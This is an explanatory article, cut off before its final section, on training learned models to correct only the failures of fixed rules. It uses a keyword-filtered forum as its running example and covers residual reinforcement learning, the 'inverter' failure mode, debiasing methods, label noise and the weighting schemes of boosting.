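# Training a learned policy to cover only the gaps left by fixed rules

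## What does it mean to train a model only for the gaps in a set of rules?

Many automated systems follow rules that people wrote in advance, such as a list of forbidden words, a formula that steers a robot arm, or a specification of states that a machine must never enter. Every such set of rules fails on some cases. Its owner can rewrite the rules, or keep them and train a model to handle the cases they get wrong or do not cover. Robotics, content moderation and language model research all use such hybrids. The model should affect the system's behavior only where the rules fail, but ordinary training alone does not ensure this.

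### A forum with a keyword filter

A forum owner might run a keyword filter that removes every post containing an insult from a list. The filter removes abuse, as intended, but it also removes posts that quote the abuse to answer it or complain about it. Philosophers of language call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies opposing them, and found that statement and reply shared an average of 3.44 consecutive words. A filter that only matches words cannot tell the two apart. The owner therefore collects the posts that the filter removed by mistake and trains a model on them to restore such posts.

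The forum is invented, but Reddit has run something close to its first half for years. Moderators there lean heavily on AutoModerator, a program that they configure with their own rules, as Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, reported after more than a year of moderating and 16 interviews. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, later went through 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. In one, AutoModerator had removed a remark about body fat because its author called himself a "europoor", a word on the racism list. In another it removed a comment containing "entrenched", because the letters "tren" were on the list for a banned topic. Among disputed cases in which a bot acted first and a human last, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal 93.46% of the time. (The communities had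 volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political, so the share may not hold for Reddit at large.)

The forum owner would want a log of such reversals as training data, but a mistake that nobody reverses looks the same in the log as a correct decision. Alipour and colleagues also found comments like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot..." among the removals in political communities, where human moderators rarely disputed them.

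In this example, the word list is the *fixed rules*, the part of the system that training does not change. The model is the *learned component*, the part that the owner trains. An *override* is a decision in which the model's output replaces or changes the filter's output. The *gate* is the mechanism that determines, for each post, whether the filter or the model decides. The forum's gate could simply send the model only the posts that the filter has removed, and restore a post when the model's score for it passes some threshold. *Spread* means overriding, or behaviour learned from overriding, in cases outside the gap that the owner trained the model to cover.

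An example shows why spread needs its own name. Suppose the filter removes 1,000 posts in a week, 150 of them by mistake. The model restores 120 of those 150, but it also restores 60 plainly abusive posts. Correct decisions on the 1,000 posts rise from 850 to 910, which may well be a worthwhile improvement. But the 60 abusive posts are *negative flips*, cases that the rules alone got right and the combined system gets wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show them. Spread can also help. If the owner trained the model on quotations and it also restores the comment about entrenchment, it has repaired a mistake outside its gap.

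### Wrong answers and missing answers

The *error gap* of a set of rules is the set of cases where the rules give a wrong answer, and the *silent gap* is the set of cases where they give no answer. A post that quotes an insult is in the filter's error gap. A post in a language that the list does not cover is in the silent gap if the forum treats "no match" as no answer. If the forum instead publishes everything the filter does not match, "no match" counts as approval, and an unlisted insult falls in the error gap. Whether a system has a silent gap therefore depends partly on its designers' choices.

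In ripple-down rules, an expert (the trainer) adds a rule each time the system errs, and the repair differs for wrong and missing conclusions. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a simulated command centre that sends out fire engines and ambulances after an earthquake. If the system reaches a wrong conclusion, some rule is too general, and the trainer attaches an exception to it. If it reaches no conclusion, the rules are too specific, and the trainer adds a rule for the uncovered case. Training usually starts from a default, "do nothing", which applies to everything. When the trainer comes across a buried civilian, the system has therefore already reached a wrong conclusion, and the trainer adds an exception that sets the goal of digging the person out. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally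 Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) makes much the same distinction for rules that language models revise. One prompt deals with a "blind spot", an error pattern that the present rules fail to capture, and another deals with "false coverage" by writing exceptions into an existing rule.

The gaps also differ in how easy they are to find, which is probably the more important difference for a learned component. A system can detect silence from the rules' own output at the moment of decision, without knowing the right answer. It can't detect errors this way, because a wrong output looks the same as a correct one. The forum's filter, for example, removes both the abuse and the complaint about the abuse, and records the same log entry for each. A person or another model has to recognise the mistake, so a gate for an error gap relies on a guess about where the rules are wrong.

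### Training, loss and reward

A learned component is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. In the simplest setting, each training example pairs a case with its right answer. The *loss* measures how far the component's output is from that answer, and training adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss. The examples come from a *training distribution*, which is the range of cases that can appear in training and how often each appears. *Generalization* is performance on cases that were not among the examples. It is most dependable when the new cases resemble the training distribution. That is a problem here because the forum owner's examples come from the gap, while the running system receives posts of every kind. A model trained only on the filter's mistakes can reach a low loss by restoring every post.

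For a system that acts over time, a *policy* is a function from the current state to an action. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when things have gone better. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy through trial and error to increase the total reward, without anyone supplying the right action. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm lower a block into the space between two standing blocks. The reward was lower the farther the block was from its goal and the more the standing blocks tilted. A policy has to try unfamiliar actions to discover better ones, so the training procedure adds random noise to its output. This exploration can be dangerous on real machinery. Because actions also determine which states come next, a policy's training distribution depends on the policy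 itself and on any fixed rules that act beside it.

### Four ways to join the parts

Write R(x) for the output of the rules on a case x, and L(x) for the output of the learned component. The simplest combination is a sum:

output = R(x) + L(x)

This requires outputs that can be added, such as motor commands or scores. In robotics, R is the *base controller*, a fixed policy, and L is the *residual*, the learned correction added to its action. ("Residual" can also mean a correction to any other fixed rule or model.) In the block task of Johannink and colleagues, the hand-designed controller uses the robot's own state to move the gripper towards its goal. The learned policy also receives the state of the blocks and handles contact and friction, which engineers can rarely model well. The formula has no separate gate, so the residual changes the action wherever it is not zero.

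A vote with weights suits yes-or-no decisions. Let +1 stand for keeping a post and −1 for removing it:

output = the sign of a·R(x) + b·L(x)

If both parts can only cast full votes, the arrangement is trivial because the part with the larger weight always wins. It becomes useful when there are several learned voters or when L can take intermediate values. With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, the model overturns a removal only when its output is above one half, so the weights act as a gate. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) object to voting where one kind of error is far worse than the other. At a desk that releases payments, a lenient vote from one source can cancel a warning from another.

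Routing gives each case to one part alone:

output = L(x) if the gate opens for x, and R(x) otherwise

This approach depends on the gate, which determines when a case goes to the model. Handschuh and colleagues base the gate on the rules' result, which can be true, false or unknown, and send a case to the model only when the result is unknown. They rule out using the model's own confidence as the gate. In their university admissions example, the rules settle two of three files. The third goes to a language model because the applicant has a degree from Bologna and an English test that the rules do not cover. An officer receives the model's assessment as a note, but it does not decide the case. The scheme works well when the rules give no answer, but it does little for the error gap, since a wrong "true" from the rules never reaches the model.

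In the remaining arrangement the learned component chooses first and the rules check its choice:

output = L(x) if the rules permit it, and a permitted substitute otherwise

A fixed mechanism that blocks or replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions in this way is called a *shield*. A shield uses rules to correct the learned component, whereas in a sum, a vote or a route the learned component corrects the rules. Rules can also correct systems that do not learn by trial and error. *Paul Compton's home page* describes a duplicate-invoice detector that its developers wrapped in ripple-down rules. The detector's conclusion stands by default, and a rule overrides it where someone has found an error.

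Real systems mix the directions. In one design that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the rules and the model each give a verdict and the strictest one applies, so the model can override a lenient rule but never a strict one. They report results from a hackathon entry that tested this design on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should have been rejected. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier blind run, before the developers had added some of the checks, 29 bad invoices in 600 got through the combination. Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun either test, and the entry used a general model with instructions and no special training on the rules' failures.

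### Why keep the rules

One reason to keep the rules, even when a model can correct them, is that people know what the rules do. Participants in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) found it easy to picture how word filters work, though they complained that the filters ignored context. Rules become less predictable when there are many of them. According to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, developers of large expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, could easily add a rule, but each addition changed the system's existing behavior.

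Rules also reduce the amount of data needed for training. The block-inserting robot of Johannink and colleagues learned faster with the controller than by reinforcement learning alone. When the standing blocks were aligned, the controller alone succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, so there was little left to learn in that case. When the blocks were misaligned, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the controller and learned policy together succeeded in 15 of 20 after less than three hours of training. A controller that already moves sensibly should also make exploration safer, though these success counts don't measure that.

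The third attraction is that fixed rules are easy to audit. When "tren" is logged as the reason for a removal, anyone can see what went wrong and which line to change. *RuleChef* (2026) measures the effect of such corrections on readable rules that pick out quantities, codes and names in text. A person gave one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules, and the resulting round of repair took 92 seconds. The F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls with both missed items and false alarms, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 for the quantities rule and improved a little for the other two. Of two classes that the feedback had not addressed, one stayed at 85.1 and the other fell from 40.4 to 37.7, so correcting a readable rule may also affect results for other classes.

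A learned filter doesn't reliably avoid the faults of a word list either. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found that AutoMod, the machine-learned chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, and let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to the hateful messages, AutoMod removed them all. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and none agreed reliably with annotators from those communities. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the result tells us more about the idea of replacing rules with a model than about what the best models can now do. On some tasks, though, the fixed rules add nothing.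 Handschuh and colleagues found that, in interviews of up to 48 questions, a reasoning model with the rules in its instructions was about as accurate as their hybrid.

The combined system keeps these advantages of the rules only to the extent that the learned component leaves the rules' decisions alone. An auditor who has read the forum's word list knows what the filter removes, but once a model can restore posts, the list no longer determines what readers will find on the site. The auditor also needs to know what the model has learned and where it acts. It might have learned to recognise someone objecting to abuse, or merely to restore anything in quotation marks, which abusers could soon exploit. Whichever it has learned, it is confined to removed posts only if the gate passes it nothing else. The owner can get what the model learns right and where it acts wrong, or the reverse, because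 the first depends mainly on the training examples and the loss, and the second on how the parts are joined.

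## What does a learner pick up if it sees only the rules' failures?

For yes/no decisions, a log of the rules' mistakes, each labeled with the right answer, is an obvious but seriously flawed training set. A learned component can make no training errors by always returning the opposite of the rules' answer and ignoring everything else about the case. If r(x) is the rules' answer on a case x, either 0 or 1, and y is the right answer, the log contains only cases where r(x) differs from y. Since there are only two possible answers, y = 1 − r(x) for every case in the log.

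Suppose a forum's rules decide 10,000 posts and get 1,000 of them wrong, and the owner trains on only those 1,000. An *inverter*, a component that always returns the opposite of the rules' answer, scores 100% on this training set. On all 10,000 posts it scores 10%, compared with 90% for the rules alone, because it also reverses the rules' 9,000 correct decisions. Each of those reversals is a negative flip. The inverter's accuracy over all cases always equals the rules' error rate, so it does more harm the better the rules are. Testing on failures held back from the same log won't reveal the problem, since the inverter scores 100% there too.

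A larger log doesn't help, because its labels contain no information beyond r(x). A learner can't use them to distinguish throwing an insult from quoting one. Any information about that difference lies in which posts are in the log, and the owner can interpret it only by comparing them with posts the rules handled correctly. If 60% of the logged posts contain quotation marks, that figure means little until the owner knows what percentage of correctly handled posts contain them.

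An inverter would be a perfect component if its gate opened exactly on the rules' mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible gate between two fixed classifiers. The gate passes a case on when the later classifier's chance of being right exceeds the earlier one's by more than a set penalty for the extra step. If the later classifier is an inverter and the penalty is zero, this gate opens wherever the rules are more likely wrong than right. The gate is then the only hard part, and a log of failures cannot train it because the log contains no cases where the gate should stay shut. A common substitute is to open the gate when the earlier classifier's confidence is low. The paper shows that this can go wrong when the later classifier is a specialist that does well on only some cases, as a component trained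 on failures is meant to be.

### Several answers, numerical corrections and silence

With more than two answers, the log does leave something to learn. Suppose the possible answers are "keep", "remove" and "ask a moderator". For a certain type of post, "keep" is right 90% of the time, "ask a moderator" 8% and "remove" 2%, and the rules always answer "keep". Among the failures the proportions become 0%, 80% and 20%. In general, an answer k with true probability p(k) appears among the failures with probability

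p(k) / (1 − p(r(x))) for every k other than r(x), and 0 for r(x) itself.

A component that fits the log well learns which answer other than the rules' is most likely, which is useful when the rules are wrong. It also learns never to give the rules' answer, because that answer is wrong in every training case. If it does this on every case, its accuracy can't exceed the rules' error rate.

For numerical outputs, the corresponding fault is a correction that is too large. If a formula for delivery times is exact for 90 deliveries in 100 and 12 minutes too short for the other 10, the average correction needed is 12 minutes over the failures and 1.2 minutes over all deliveries. A component that is trained on the failures and can't recognise the late deliveries adds 12 minutes to every estimate, which raises the average error from 1.2 minutes to 10.8. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in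 such an average, but their typical size is still larger among the failures, because cases are classed as failures when their errors are large.

In a silent gap, the rules give no answer, so the component can't learn to reverse it. If the forum's word list covers only English, a component trained on Spanish posts has to learn something about abuse in Spanish. But nothing in its data determines what it does with English posts, so two components that agree on every training post could still disagree on every English one. This matters less than it does for an error gap, because the gate can detect when the rules are silent and use the component only then.

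### Why reweighting cannot repair the log

The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case that it has too few of. Here the sample has none of the cases that the rules got right, and weighting can't make up for cases that are missing entirely. Weighted training minimises the sum of wᵢ·ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i and wᵢ is its weight. If the loss counts errors, the inverter's loss is zero on every case in the log, so the sum is zero whatever the weights.

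Always inverting the rules' answers no longer earns a perfect score once the training data includes cases the rules got right. If failures make up a share s of the total training weight, this inverter scores s and a copy of the rules scores 1 − s. When s is one half, neither does better than a coin toss. An early form of boosting builds in this balance.

Without such cases, the outcome depends partly on whether the component receives the rules' output, r(x), as an input. If it does, reversing that output is about the simplest function it can learn. Withholding r(x) may not help, because the component can often infer it from the post. The forum's failures are harmless posts that contain a listed word and abusive posts that contain none. The component can fit both by learning the word list in reverse, keeping posts that contain a listed word and removing those that don't. Removing the listed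 words from its inputs would prevent this, but if all the failures are wrongful removals, restoring every post still fits the log.

The same log also fits a better hypothesis, one that recognises quotation and complaint as well as unlisted abuse. Which hypothesis a network learns depends largely on which is easier to learn. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched digit in 99% of the training set, then tested on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for one trained on unbiased images. A network trained on the same biased images to name the colour scored 99.97%. The correlation was identical in both tasks, but it lowered accuracy only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the correct one.

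Theoretical work supports this, though for a much simpler problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network whose task requires combining two inputs, while a simpler feature correlates with the answer. The simpler feature eventually suppresses the real one, and it always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. In a log of the rules' failures, the correlation is perfect but negative, because the right answer is always the opposite of the rules' answer. No method can tell a shortcut from the intended solution on such data without a further assumption. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task, and trains one network to avoid what another has learned.

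### Experiments that favour a model's mistakes

Several groups have trained models mainly on another model's mistakes, usually to keep the new model from relying on a shortcut. In these experiments the other model is also learned, and the researchers discard it afterwards. The results are therefore evidence about what a learner picks up from mistakes, but they provide little evidence about gates.

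The method that Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. A special loss pushes the "biased" network towards whatever it already finds easy. The "debiased" network trains on the same examples, each with the weight

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + debiased network's loss).

If the biased network's loss on an image is 2.0 and the other network's is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the biased network's loss is instead 0.01, the weight drops to about 0.02. Easy images therefore stay in the training data but get little weight. With 99.5% of the training images fitting the shortcut, accuracy on balanced test images rose from 35.34% to 63.39% for coloured digits and from 17.93% to 31.66% for a set of photographs with artificial corruptions.

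The method's success depended on where the mistakes came from. When Nam and colleagues gave the biased network ordinary training, it partly learned the real task, and accuracy on coloured digits was 49.90%, compared with 50.34% with no correction and 74.01% with the full method. Debiasing also lowered accuracy on images that fitted the shortcut. An ordinary network got 100% of these right, while the debiased one got about 80%, roughly the same as on images that didn't fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, classes the method as "be different" supervision, which forces a final model to differ from a biased one. If nothing limits the difference, the final model becomes an inverter.

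In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplified the procedure. They briefly trained an ordinary model, then trained a final model on the same data with each example the first had misclassified repeated many times. They judged the final model by its accuracy on the worst group. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Most waterbirds appear against water, and the worst group is waterbirds on land. The shortcut is gender in CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a person is blond; negation words in MultiNLI, where it is to tell whether one sentence follows from another; and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments, where it is to tell whether a comment is toxic. Unlike the other methods, Group DRO, the benchmark in the last column, uses a group label on every training example.

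| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The number of repeats was 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the two text sets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the published figures imply that about 257 of them were on the list of mistakes. Repeated 100 times, those images make up roughly 85% of the final model's training data. An inverter would score about 85% on this data, and a model that recognises birds would score close to 100%, so the remaining 15% is enough to make inversion the worse solution.

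Average accuracy still fell, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Blond men, the worst group in CelebA, are under 1% of the test images, so nearly all of the drop there came from photographs of other people. The gains also depended on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training.

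Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, measured a similar trade-off in text. They reduced the weight of training examples that a briefly trained model already got right. In a task that involved spotting duplicate questions, this raised the F1 score for non-duplicate pairs from 17.6 to 69.9 on a challenge set designed to defeat shortcuts, but lowered it from 92.9 to 86.7 on ordinary data. Gradually restoring the weight of the easy examples during training raised the ordinary score to 88.6 and lowered the challenge score to 61.8.

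If a learned first model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and stops getting them wrong, so they disappear from the list of failures. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) points out that this can happen within very few epochs, or passes through the data. Training doesn't change a fixed word list, so its failures stay available.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) describe the experiment closest to training on failures alone. They froze all but the final layer of a trained network and adjusted that layer using only the held-out examples with the highest loss, which included some correctly classified ones if they selected more examples than there were mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 92.6% on Waterbirds, 83.0% on CelebA and 72.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 81.9%, 67.2% and 69.2% for ordinary training with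 balanced classes. Since accuracy was higher on all three, the network evidently did not learn simply to reverse its original predictions.

This is probably because adjustment started from a working network and could only recombine the features it already had, and because the researchers picked the settings on a validation set that would have exposed an inverter. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the selected examples was as low as 0% after training, so the improvement there can't have come from learning to classify them correctly. Adjusting on random examples gave 91.1% on Waterbirds and 80.2% on CelebA, nearly as high as adjusting on mistakes. On CivilComments, random examples gave 80.5%, against 62.7% for mistakes. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that selecting mistakes yields the most difficult or noisiest examples.

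A small number of counterexamples can help a model that already works. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image classifier had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles, and adding the patch to other images changed 33.5% of its predictions. After updates on 10 to 200 relevant counterexamples, the patch changed about 10% of predictions, compared with 1.2% for a classifier that had never learned the association.

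### Label errors collect in the apparent gap

In practice, some of the labels in the log are wrong, and selecting only the rules' failures concentrates these errors. Suppose the rules are wrong on 5% of 10,000 posts, and annotators mislabel 2% of all posts, independently of the rules. Of the 500 real mistakes, 490 have correct labels and appear as failures. Of the 9,500 correct decisions, 190 have wrong labels and also appear as failures. The training set then contains 680 posts, or 6.8% of the total, and about 28% of them are mislabeled, compared with 2% of the full log.

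The more accurate the rules are, the larger the share of their apparent failures that are actually label errors. If the rules are wrong as often as the labels, the share is exactly half. If the rules are wrong on 1% of posts and the labels on 2%, it is about two thirds. Each of these mislabeled posts trains the learner to override a correct decision. The inverter fits them as perfectly as it fits the real failures, so the training loss can be low even when many of the labels are wrong.

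Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, repeated the final-layer experiment on misclassified examples only, after flipping some of the labels in the adjustment data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.8% with clean labels to 7.6% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 0.7% with 30% flipped. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. An inverter would score this low, but so would a model that gave every example the same answer.

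A related method that gives mistakes extra weight but keeps all the other examples fell only to 79.3% at 10% noise, then to 19.5% at 30%. On CelebA with 20% noise, however, it scored 0%, while the mistakes-only method scored 60% after tuning had cut its training set to two examples.

Loss functions that resist label noise do not solve the problem, because a model trained with one correctly disagrees with the wrong labels, and the selection step then counts each disagreement as a mistake. Stromberg and colleagues had more success when they first cleaned the labels, replacing each one with the majority label among the most similar examples. The mistakes-only method then reached 89.6% on Waterbirds with 10% label noise.

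That repair assumes that label errors are scattered evenly. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels only in the small groups where the shortcut fails. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, the neighbour-based method's score on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels in those groups are wrong, so a majority vote among neighbours is likely to spread the error. A forum could easily have such errors, since a hurried moderator may misread a quoted insult for the same reason the filter does.

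Recent methods rely less on mistakes and more on a small set of examples with trustworthy labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to weight the training data, and its worst-group accuracy declined only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong. The method of Jo and colleagues gives more weight to training examples that resemble trusted examples of the same class. With 30% of all labels flipped, it scored 85.3% on Waterbirds, against 68.9% for the neighbour-based method. With no added noise, it scored 90.9%, against 83.8% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. It still needs trusted examples from every group, and handling a group with none remains an open problem.

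## Why does boosting also train on cases already answered correctly?

Boosting combines several inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one, training each new classifier with extra emphasis on the mistakes of the earlier ones. A classifier trained only on those mistakes could succeed by reversing the earlier answers. Boosting prevents this by keeping the correctly answered cases in the training data, and its best-known forms give those cases exactly half of the total weight.

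### Schapire's three hypotheses

Boosting began as an answer to a theoretical question. A *weak* learning algorithm returns a hypothesis (a trained classifier) that does slightly better than guessing, while a *strong* one can reach any accuracy short of perfection. Both have to succeed whatever the distribution of cases. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem with a weak algorithm also has a strong one. Running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote isn't enough, because every run might make the same mistakes. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer is yes, with a procedure that changes the training data between runs:

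1. Train a hypothesis h₁ on ordinary examples.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw ordinary examples until h₁ gets one right. On tails, draw until h₁ gets one wrong. Repeat this to collect a training set for h₂.
3. Train h₃ only on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.
4. On a new case, return the shared answer if h₁ and h₂ agree, and h₃'s answer if they don't.

If each hypothesis has an error rate of at most a on its own training distribution, and a is below one half, the combination's error rate on ordinary cases is at most 3a² − 2a³. This bound is 0.216 when a is 0.3, and 0.028 when a is 0.1.

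Counting errors on 1,000 posts shows where the second figure comes from. Suppose h₁ is wrong on 100 posts, and h₂ is wrong on a tenth of those and a tenth of the other 900. Both are wrong on 10 posts, which h₃ can't correct. They disagree on 180 posts, 90 where only h₁ is wrong and 90 where only h₂ is. If h₃ is wrong on a tenth of the 180, it adds 18 errors, for a total of 28. The total doesn't depend on how h₂'s errors divide between the two halves of its training data. For example, if h₂ corrects all 100 of h₁'s mistakes but is wrong on 180 of the other posts, h₁ and h₂ disagree on 280 posts and h₃ gets 28 of them wrong.

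Schapire then applies the procedure to its own output. The bound falls from 0.3 to 0.216, 0.120, 0.040 and then 0.005, and reaching 0.005 takes up to 81 hypotheses.

The coin toss in step 2 rules out the inverter, because copying h₁ and reversing it both score 50% on a balanced stream. A weak algorithm must score higher than that, so h₂ must contain some information that h₁ lacks.

A crude answer can still do well on the balanced stream, though. Suppose h₁ is a forum's word filter that has removed 1,000 of 10,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and was right to leave up the other 9,000. On the balanced stream, "keep everything" scores about 96%, because it is right about all the wrongful removals and most of the filter's correct decisions. But if h₂ is "keep everything", it disagrees with the filter on the 1,000 removed posts. The procedure would therefore train h₃ on all of these, the 850 correct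 removals as well as the 150 mistakes, and use it only on removed posts. This restriction is the gate proposed for the forum at the start, and the 1,000 removed posts are a suitable training set for it.

The training data for h₃ can be as narrow as a log of failures, but this is safe for two reasons. First, h₃ decides only the kind of case it was trained on, those where h₁ and h₂ disagree, and the system can detect disagreement from their outputs without knowing the right answer. Second, its training data include cases that h₁ got right, so h₃ can't get a perfect score just by reversing h₁. The combination can still produce negative flips. In the count of 1,000 posts, if h₃'s 18 errors divide evenly between cases h₁ got right and cases it got wrong, the combination repairs 81 of h₁'s mistakes and spoils 9 of its correct answers.

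The main difficulty is finding enough mistakes. If h₁ is wrong on 1% of cases, step 2 needs about 100 labeled examples for each mistake it collects. Schapire reduces this number by deliberately making h₁ give wrong answers some of the time during training, then restores the original h₁ in the final combination.

### AdaBoost's weights

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced, replaces the filter with weights on a fixed training set. In each round a weak algorithm trains on the weighted examples and returns a hypothesis with weighted error ε. AdaBoost then computes

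β = ε / (1 − ε),

multiplies the weight of every correctly classified example by β, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples of equal weight and the first hypothesis gets 100 of them wrong, so ε is 0.1 and β is 1/9. The total weight of the 900 correct examples drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the 100 mistakes keep their total weight of 0.1. After rescaling, each group has half the weight, and a single mistake counts nine times as much as a single correct example. The same balance follows from any error rate between 0 and 1, since (1 − ε)·β always equals ε. Freund and Schapire point out that the previous hypothesis always has an error of exactly one half on the new weights.

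The final classifier is a vote in which each hypothesis has weight ln(1/β). With errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three rounds, the weights are about 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two later hypotheses can outvote the first only if they agree. The share of training examples that the final classifier misclassifies is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds, where ε is the error in each round. If the error is 0.3 in every round, each factor is about 0.917, and the bound after 50 rounds is about 1.3%.

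Unlike Schapire's earlier procedure, AdaBoost has no gate, so every hypothesis votes on every case, including the easy ones that had little weight in its training. In the example above, a second hypothesis with a weighted error of 0.2 could be wrong on 360 of the 900 examples that the first got right. The first hypothesis would outvote it on those, but later hypotheses may give the same wrong answers. AdaBoost therefore relies only on the balance of votes to limit the spread of errors to cases already answered correctly.

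### Starting from a fixed model's scores

Gradient boosting generalises the idea from weighting cases to correcting their scores. It keeps a running score f(x) for each case, finds the change in the scores that would reduce the loss fastest, fits a new hypothesis to that change, and adds a multiple of the hypothesis to f. If the loss is the squared error, that change is the residual, y − f(x), so each new hypothesis is fitted to the remaining errors. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) describes AdaBoost as a procedure of this kind.

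The running score usually starts at zero or some other constant, but it can also start at the output of a fixed model. The first residuals are then that model's errors on all cases, with zeros wherever it was right. For example, the delivery-time formula from the previous section is exact for 90 deliveries in 100 and 12 minutes too short for the other 10. Suppose 8 of the late deliveries and 2 of the punctual ones go to uphill addresses. If the first hypothesis splits deliveries by whether the address is uphill, it predicts the average residual for each group, which is 9.6 minutes for uphill addresses and 16 seconds for the rest. Adding these predictions to the formula's output reduces the average error from 1.2 minutes to 0.85.

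Some of the correction still spreads to the 90 punctual deliveries. Their estimates were exact and are now wrong, 88 by 16 seconds and 2 by 9.6 minutes. Later rounds can reduce these errors if the inputs distinguish punctual deliveries from the others, but training on them only pulls the correction towards zero.

For yes/no decisions, the starting score also determines how much weight the rules' correct decisions get. In the form of boosting that minimises the logistic loss, an example has weight

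1 / (1 + exp(y·f(x))),

where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to +1. Suppose a set of rules is 90% accurate and its starting scores express 90% confidence. Each correct decision then has weight 0.1 and each mistake 0.9. Since there are nine times as many correct decisions, the two groups have equal total weight, just as in AdaBoost.

If the scores express 99% confidence but the rules are only 90% accurate, the mistakes get about 92% of the weight. A rule that just outputs "remove" has, taken literally, a confidence of 100%. Every correct decision would then have zero weight, so training would again use only the mistakes. Anyone boosting from such a rule should convert its answer into a score that matches its measured accuracy, preferably with separate figures for removals and approvals.

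Schapire's overview also describes a method, due to Rochery and colleagues, that uses hand-written rules in another way. It sorts telephone callers' spoken requests into categories. An expert writes rules that map keywords to categories and give each answer a probability p(x). The booster then minimises

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + η·Σ RE(p(x) ‖ q(x)),

where q(x) is the probability that the boosted model gives. The first sum measures fit to the labeled examples. RE, the relative entropy, is zero where the model agrees with the expert's rules and grows as they diverge. If the rules give a category 90%, the penalty is 0.37 when the model gives it 50%, and 1.76 when the model gives it 10%. The number η sets how much the rules count against the data.

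*Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005) reports experiments on four datasets in which such prior knowledge could substantially improve classification. However, the penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it pulls the model towards the rules as strongly where they are wrong as elsewhere. A high η therefore limits changes to the rules' correct answers, but also limits how far the model can fix their mistakes. Better overall accuracy doesn't show how many calls the keywords sorted correctly but the combined model got wrong.

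### Wrong labels

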